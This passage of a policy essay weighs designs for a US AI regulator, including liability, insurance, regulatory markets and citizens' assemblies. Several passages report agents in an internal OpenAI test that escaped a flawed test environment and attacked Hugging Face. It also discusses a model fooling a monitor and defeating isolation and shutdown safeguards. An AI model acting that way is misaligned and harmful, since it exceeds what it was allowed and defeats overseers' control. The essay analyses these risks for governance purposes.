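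Improving the tests would help more than running more of them. Kaur, who works for a security company's research lab, calculates that one attempt by a skilled team is worth about 4,400 ordinary prompts if the attempt would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. Researchers could estimate those two percentages for many kinds of misuse, but not for loss of control, because they have no model known to be uncontrollable on which to calibrate the test.

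A certificate that rests on such weak evidence could do harm by making people less careful. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators let banks hold less capital against securities with high credit ratings, and banks came to rely on the ratings instead of examining the securities themselves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that rating agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received Moody's top grade in 2006. Official certification of an AI model might similarly persuade a hospital or an electricity company to drop its own checks.

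This objection is strong against a regulator that certifies models as safe, but a regulator can also inspect the laboratory around the model. The critics' own account of the July breach describes problems in the laboratory. LeCun blames a badly built test environment. Townhall's *AI Experts Say That the 'Rogue AI' Scare Was Overblown* (2026), which opposes new regulation, quotes a technology founder who says there was a live route to the internet and nobody was watching the agents. It also reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed what was happening and let the test continue. An inspector could check for an open network connection, or ask who was on duty overnight, without knowing how the model thinks.

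Inspection of this kind is also limited, because it works only while ordinary security measures can contain the system. If a future model could find weaknesses that no inspector knows about, a laboratory could pass every check and still fail to contain it.

### The price of delay

A regulator that fears blame will tend to be too slow, because nobody sees the deaths caused by a useful medicine arriving late. Economists have tried to measure this harm in the American drug industry. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to 16, and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Other countries also had fewer new drugs in those years, so the law can't explain the whole fall.

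Evidence from the 1990s is better because approval times changed while the legal standard stayed largely the same. From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees so that it could hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Much of the earlier delay was therefore avoidable, and money for staff removed some of it.

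An AI regulator might not get that money. Ball cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress support the controls, but the bureau still has outdated computers and too small a budget. Fees from developers could pay for an AI regulator, though Congress would have to let the regulator keep them.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known estimate of regulation's effect on software. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR drove out about a third of those available, while the arrival of new apps fell by half. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles personal data, including one-person developers. A regulator for the handful of companies that train frontier models would affect far fewer businesses,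 so the study is stronger evidence against broad AI laws than against such a regulator.

A regulator could delay real benefits from AI. In Reason's *Anthropic Co-Founder* (2026), Jack Clark says that his company helped the makers of Ozempic cut the time spent on part of their clinical trial paperwork from about two months to a week. Clark has a commercial interest in making this claim. Existing models also already do this work, so a review of new frontier models would delay only the additional benefits of those models.

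Many opponents of regulation, including Trump, worry more about China than about delay itself. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers unreleased models.

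Amodei's proposed wait before new models take part in AI research could last 90 days, about as long as Raschka estimates the whole lead to be. Repeated waits would also add up. A company that needs six months to build each generation would build four in two years, but only three with a two-month wait each time.

The American lead would not necessarily shrink by the full length of the delay. Some developers speed up their work by training on the answers of stronger models, a practice called distillation that Amodei wants to stop when it is done on an industrial scale. These developers would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 also require companies to complete a security assessment before many chatbots can serve the public. No one has measured how far these effects would offset a delay.

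The China argument also depends on what people fear. The nationality of the leading company matters a great deal if the danger is a hostile government with better cyberweapons, but much less if the danger is a system that nobody can control. However, a rule that binds only American companies can't prevent the second danger. Both dangers are reasons for an international agreement, and the second gives the United States a strong reason to seek one.

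### Who would control the power to block a model?

LeCun has called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, TVW reports, because people will get most of their information through AI. Whoever can block a model could then influence what the public reads. In China, for example, the 2023 rules that require security assessments also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the officials who check a system's safety also check its politics.

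The American government used its existing powers over AI companies aggressively in 2026. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* traces the label to a dispute over Anthropic's Pentagon contract, which restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Officials wanted looser terms, and the company would not give up those two limits.

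On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered that no foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence. Anthropic switched both models off. The company said officials had misunderstood a possible way around Fable's safeguards, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The department withdrew the order 18 days later, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

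These episodes show that the fear is realistic, but none involved an AI regulator. Officials used export and procurement powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. A law written for AI could require them to name a specific danger, show their evidence and meet deadlines. A draft Senate bill under negotiation in September would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Even without such a law, courts gave Anthropic some help. One federal judge paused Hegseth's label, but an appeals court refused to do so in a parallel case.

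A new AI law protects companies only if it replaces the government's existing powers. If it merely adds to them, a president who loses under that law could use export controls instead. The FRONTIER Act would block the use of other powers only when the ground for acting is imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could still act against the same company on a different ground. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, a president could probably also dismiss a regulator who refused to cooperate.

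### Courts, insurers and existing regulators

Liability law appeals to critics of regulation because officials don't have to predict anything. Companies choose their own precautions and pay if they choose badly. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. Even Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and saw OpenAI's agents break into it, said in an interview quoted in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs adapting and enforcing.

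The breach also shows a weakness of liability. Hugging Face contained the intrusion at modest cost, so a court would presumably award modest damages. The same mistake with a more capable group of agents could be disastrous, but those damages would not account for that risk. Ball gives another example. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, police would have to pursue every case, while the developer who could have prevented them all might owe nothing.

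A regulator could weaken liability if companies could use its approval as a legal defence. Townhall predicts that large developers would claim they had followed the rules and leave taxpayers to pay. Lawmakers can avoid this by stating that compliance is no defence. American courts often treat federal safety standards as a minimum, so a carmaker that meets them can still lose a lawsuit.

Insurers can inspect clients and charge careless ones more. Major insurers now want to exclude AI from company policies, so Congress would probably have to create the market, as it did in a similar way for nuclear power in 1957. American reactor operators must buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. The law also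 limits the industry's liability, and it works alongside a federal regulator that licenses every reactor.

Another option is to strengthen the regulators that already exist. *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the Tony Blair Institute recommends this for Britain instead of an all-encompassing AI bill. A medicines regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI office would, and can judge a diagnostic tool by its effect on patients. American agencies are also using powers they already have. Infobae reports that the FTC has sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy.

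Sector regulators leave a gap because they deal with products in use in their sector, such as AI that advises patients or approves loans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, which no sector regulator supervises.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They recommend resilience, making society better able to absorb harm from any source. To stop AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would rely more on email filters and browser protections than on training models to refuse to write them. They oppose trying to restrict powerful models to a few companies, partly because everyone would then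 depend on those companies' safeguards, and one failure could affect everyone.

The July breach provides evidence for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Hugging Face's defences worked, which supports their case for resilience. But the agents did harm before any organisation had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor support some government action, including reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and research that reduces uncertainty, and a modest regulator could oversee all of these. They mainly object to licensing and other restrictions on who may build capable models.

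### A market in regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes a middle position. The government would set the required results and license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the results. For self-driving cars, the government could set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles and let the private regulators choose how to meet it.

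Loss of control has no measure comparable to deaths per billion miles, so officials could not tell a good private regulator from a lax one until something went badly wrong. Without such a measure, competition rewards whichever regulator is cheapest or most lenient. The proposal is therefore a better solution to slow, underpaid officials than to missing knowledge.

Ball's version makes participation voluntary and rewards it with protection from lawsuits when customers misuse a model. That avoids forcing small developers to pay, but a reckless company could stay out and risk being sued. The House's FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, since it would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

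### Which objections apply to every design?

| Objection | Designs it weakens |
|---|---|
| Officials depend on companies for knowledge and staff | Every design |
| National rules don't bind foreign developers | Every national design, most of all those that slow companies down |
| Tests can't rule out rare or hidden failures | Approval before release, and private verifiers who must judge catastrophic risk |
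| Compliance costs favour large companies | Rules with no exemption for small developers |
| Open models can't meet the conditions | Rules that require monitoring or recall |
| Useful products arrive late | Approval before release, especially with too few staff |
| Politicians reward allies and punish critics | Powers to block models without fixed grounds and a quick appeal |
| Other industries lobby to hold AI back | Regulators with a broad remit |
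| Courts, insurers or sector regulators could do it | Regulators that duplicate them, but not inspection of laboratories |

A regulator's dependence on companies for knowledge is the hardest objection to design around, because most people who understand frontier models work for the firms that build them. The alternatives have the same problem. Courts need the companies' documents, insurers need their accident records, and private regulators would hire from the same small group of experts. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have recruited capable staff, as Ball concedes, so the dependence is only partial.

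A body that inspects laboratories and collects incident reports avoids most of the other objections, since it doesn't certify models, delay launches or choose customers. But it couldn't stop a company that ignored its findings. Giving it that power would bring back the risks of favouritism and delay, along with the problem of missing tests. Fixed grounds for using the power, deadlines and appeals can reduce those risks, but not the problem of missing tests.

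## How much weight should public fear carry?

Most arguments for and against an AI regulator are about whether it would work. It is a separate question whether a government should create one because most of its citizens are afraid. Some people argue that anyone exposed to a risk is entitled to a say in whether companies take it. Others argue that fear is a poor guide to danger and produces bad laws. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have tried to combine the two views by letting the public decide how much risk is acceptable and having experts measure it.

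### The right to a say

On 15 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told a conference in Washington that "the public has had virtually no input into the AI revolution", Common Dreams reports. Republicans shared the platform. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) quotes Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, on his fear of mass unemployment. Sanders's complaint rests on a principle familiar from environmental disputes. If a factory might poison a river, people downstream have a claim to be heard because it is their water, whatever the factory's chemists conclude. People who never use AI would also suffer if a company lost control of a dangerous system, and they can't opt out.

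Voters seem to agree. Gold reports that Democrats and Republicans in a September poll thought the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But few people would side with billionaires on such a question, and the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the industry had just helped to defeat. The 1,502 registered voters polled also ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. Still, people can want a right to object without expecting to use it often, as most homeowners do with planning applications.

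Sanders exaggerated, since senators who feared voters' anger kept state AI laws alive in 2025, and residents of dozens of places voted on data centres. The complaint is fairer about frontier models. When the Senate took up AI in 2023, its leader held nine closed-door forums, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Technology executives attended, but the press and public were not allowed in.

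This argument doesn't depend on fear, because people affected by AI should be heard even if they are calm. Being heard doesn't entitle them to the decision they want. Delay also puts people at risk, and a patient with an incurable disease may reasonably want AI research to go faster.

The argument also gives no special authority to an American majority. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and a system that escaped its operators could cross borders. In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the campaign group Eumans objects to terms set by "a handful of companies and two governments". But people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans are, so a vote of everyone at risk might favour a faster pace than American voters want.

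### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began studying why people fear some dangers more than others. In one study, they asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first. A group of 15 professional risk assessors put it 20th and motor vehicles first. Only the professionals' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year.

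In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic showed that two factors accounted for much of how people rated 81 hazards. The first, dread, was high for hazards that people felt unable to control, that could kill many people at once, or whose risks fell on people who got none of the benefit. The second was high for hazards that were new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by scientists. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

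Losing control of AI fits both descriptions closely. People would probably fear it whether the true chance were one in ten or one in ten million, so the number of frightened people is weak evidence of how likely it is. But Slovic did not conclude that the public was irrational. Ordinary people were considering factors that death tolls leave out, such as whether the victims had chosen the risk, and he thought these concerns were legitimate.

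### When frightened politicians write laws

After several severe dog attacks on people in 1991, the British Parliament quickly passed the Dangerous Dogs Act, which banned pit bull terriers and a few other types. Many types that weren't banned also bite, and the rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster was more expensive. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that it cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the lost nuclear power.

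An essay in the magazine New Humanist warns that fear of superintelligence could also lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Such powers can outlast the emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later used one section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 an official review board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress had set the section to expire at the end of 2005, but kept extending it until 2020.

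The Patriot Act and the Dangerous Dogs Act were both hurried responses to a shock. AI legislation has moved much more slowly. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposal into the AI Act, which New Humanist still criticises for having regular reviews but no expiry date. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point, because an order suspending a model would lapse after 90 days unless officials made new findings. The greater danger is a law that Congress writes in the weeks after a serious AI accident, which is a reason to write a careful one beforehand.

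### Experts who are also afraid

The professionals in Slovic's research were much less worried about nuclear power than the public was. Many AI specialists, by contrast, share the public's fear. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. LeCun puts it well below 1%.

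The agreement between experts and the public is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Britons' fear of extinction from AI jumped in 2023, just as senior researchers were issuing public warnings, so much of the public probably got the idea from them. Citing both groups as evidence would then count the same warning twice, and public fear would be about as reliable as the experts' reasons, which experts disagree about.

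Accident statistics can't settle the disagreement, because the catastrophe people fear has never happened, and if it were extinction, nobody would be left to record it. Suppose people have used capable AI agents for three years without a catastrophe. If the chance of one each year is *p*, the chance of three years without one is (1 − *p*)³, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above 63%. The record therefore rules out only very high annual risks.

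This removes one reason to dismiss the fear but gives no reason to share it. The same calculation gives 63% for any three-year-old invention, including a harmless one. AI is different because there is evidence about how a catastrophe could happen, such as agents that attack outside systems during a test. Governments should judge how likely the danger is from that evidence, not from the number of worried people.

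### Who sets the limit and who measures the risk

Aviation shows how people can separate the choice of a limit from its measurement. American and European regulators accept a design only if each failure that could destroy an airliner is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. When officials worked out this figure, airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Officials made the value judgement that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. The rest was arithmetic and engineering. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹).

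In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a similar goal, that a nearby resident's risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other kinds of accidents. If the risk from other accidents is about one in 2,000 a year, the limit is one in 2 million. Engineers estimate how often each chain of failures would occur. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the backup cooling fails one time in 100 and the operators fail to correct it one time in 10, the whole chain would happen about once in a million years.

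The public had only an indirect role in this. Appointed commissioners chose the American goal after workshops and written comments. In Britain, an inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor recommended that the safety authorities publish the levels of risk they considered tolerable so that people could debate them. The authorities did so in 1988.

*AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but that no common benchmark exists. No legislature has yet set a limit for these companies.

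Measuring the risk is the harder problem. The nuclear calculation works only if the pipe, the pump and the operators mostly fail for separate reasons. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards (a monitor, an isolated network and a shutdown procedure), and each fails one time in 100. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. But a model that can fool the monitor may also be able to defeat the other two, so the true figure could be close to one in 100, which is 10,000 times higher.

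Even if Parliament voted that the annual chance of losing control must stay below one in a million, nobody could tell whether a model complied. Voters can still decide whether, when the risk is unknown, a company may proceed until someone shows that its model is dangerous or must wait until it can show that the model is controllable. Experts have no special authority over that choice, and most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll agreed that companies should wait.

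People seem willing to leave the technical work to specialists. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle AI guardrails.

### Giving citizens a formal role

Several writers want randomly selected citizens to make the value judgements. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly say how much risk society is prepared to bear, set limits on emergency action in advance, and review afterwards whether officials respected them. Specialists would diagnose each incident, because diagnosis has to be quick and may involve dangerous information. Setting the limits beforehand would also guard against officials adopting powers in a panic.

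*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen citizens to serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three "constitutions", documents that describe how an AI model should behave. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. The government's AI testers would analyse the candidate constitutions but not choose between them. Experts from government and industry would write the training material, however, so they could influence the council before it voted.

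A council in one country can't speak for everyone at risk. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that represents the whole world. They compare AI companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, so each will cooperate if they trust the others to do the same. Evaluators inside the companies could check that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and all sides could trust an assembly independent of every company and state as a witness. This works only if every company prefers the shared slowdown. If a company would still gain by speeding up while its rivals waited, trust would not be enough and somebody would have to impose a penalty.

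### What people think after hearing both sides

A deliberative poll surveys a sample of people, gives them balanced information, lets them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. A citizens' assembly usually lasts several weekends and ends with recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a recent example, in which about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations after a three-month process that covered AI among many other subjects.

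Some evidence suggests that people in group discussions respond to reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people voiced in discussion predicted how their group's opinion would shift, and predicted it more strongly when speakers justified their statements well.

The evidence closest to the question of a regulator comes from a simpler exercise without discussion. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which 1,202 American adults read arguments for and against several proposals. Experts from each side had reviewed the arguments. On regulating AI that makes decisions about people's lives, between 59% and 69% found the arguments against convincing, for instance that it would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments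 in favour convincing. In the end, 79% supported requiring such systems to pass a government test before use, and 78% supported letting the government audit them and order repairs. Support for the test had been 81% a year earlier.

The survey covered AI in areas such as hiring, banking and healthcare, so it doesn't measure support for controls on superintelligence. But its results counter a common objection to ordinary polls, that people favour regulation only because nobody has told them the drawbacks. Most respondents accepted that the drawbacks were real and still wanted the tests.

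Discussion seems to make people more positive about AI itself. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a weekend of online discussions about how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in four countries and a comparison group of 1,108 who did not take part. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report the share who thought AI had a positive impact:

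| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants also became more aware of AI's faults. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots copy biases from their training data rose by more than 11 points.

Chang and colleagues' claim that the results apply to each country's general population is doubtful. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, about a third of whom were interested in taking part, and 1,545 did. Nearly 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In a survey that July, Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Weighting by age, gender, race and education can't remove a difference that large. Meta, which makes chatbots, chose the countries, although an advisory committee vetted the briefing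 materials.

Two other exercises found similar shifts. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before it is final. A deliberative poll with a control group, summarised by Stanford's CDDRL, found that people became more supportive of using AI in refugee placement, welfare and parole decisions as they learned more.

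These studies strengthen the evidence from ordinary polls that people want oversight, and make it less likely that those polls reflect hostility to AI. People who hear both sides still want outside tests, and they become more willing to use AI that has safeguards. That agrees with the forced-choice polls, in which voters preferred safety standards to a ban. However, no published deliberative poll appears to have asked about losing control of AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national one, held in October 2025 with 202 participants, but it dealt with algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare.

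South Korea's experience with nuclear power is the best available guide to what might happen if a government used a deliberative poll to advise it on AI. In 2017 the South Korean government used one to advise it on whether to finish two partly built reactors. At first, 36.6% of the panel wanted to resume construction, 27.6% wanted to stop and 35.8% were undecided. After studying the subject for a month and meeting for three days, 59.5% voted to resume and 40.5% to stop, and the government followed the result. Among people with an opinion at the start, 57% had supported resuming, so the balance barely changed and the main effect was that undecided people chose a side.

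AI simulations cannot yet replace such a panel. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that AI agents built from the South Korean participants' survey records reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. In Politico's September poll on pausing AI, about a fifth of Americans took neither side, more than the 17-point gap between the two sides. It would take a real panel to find out which way they would go.
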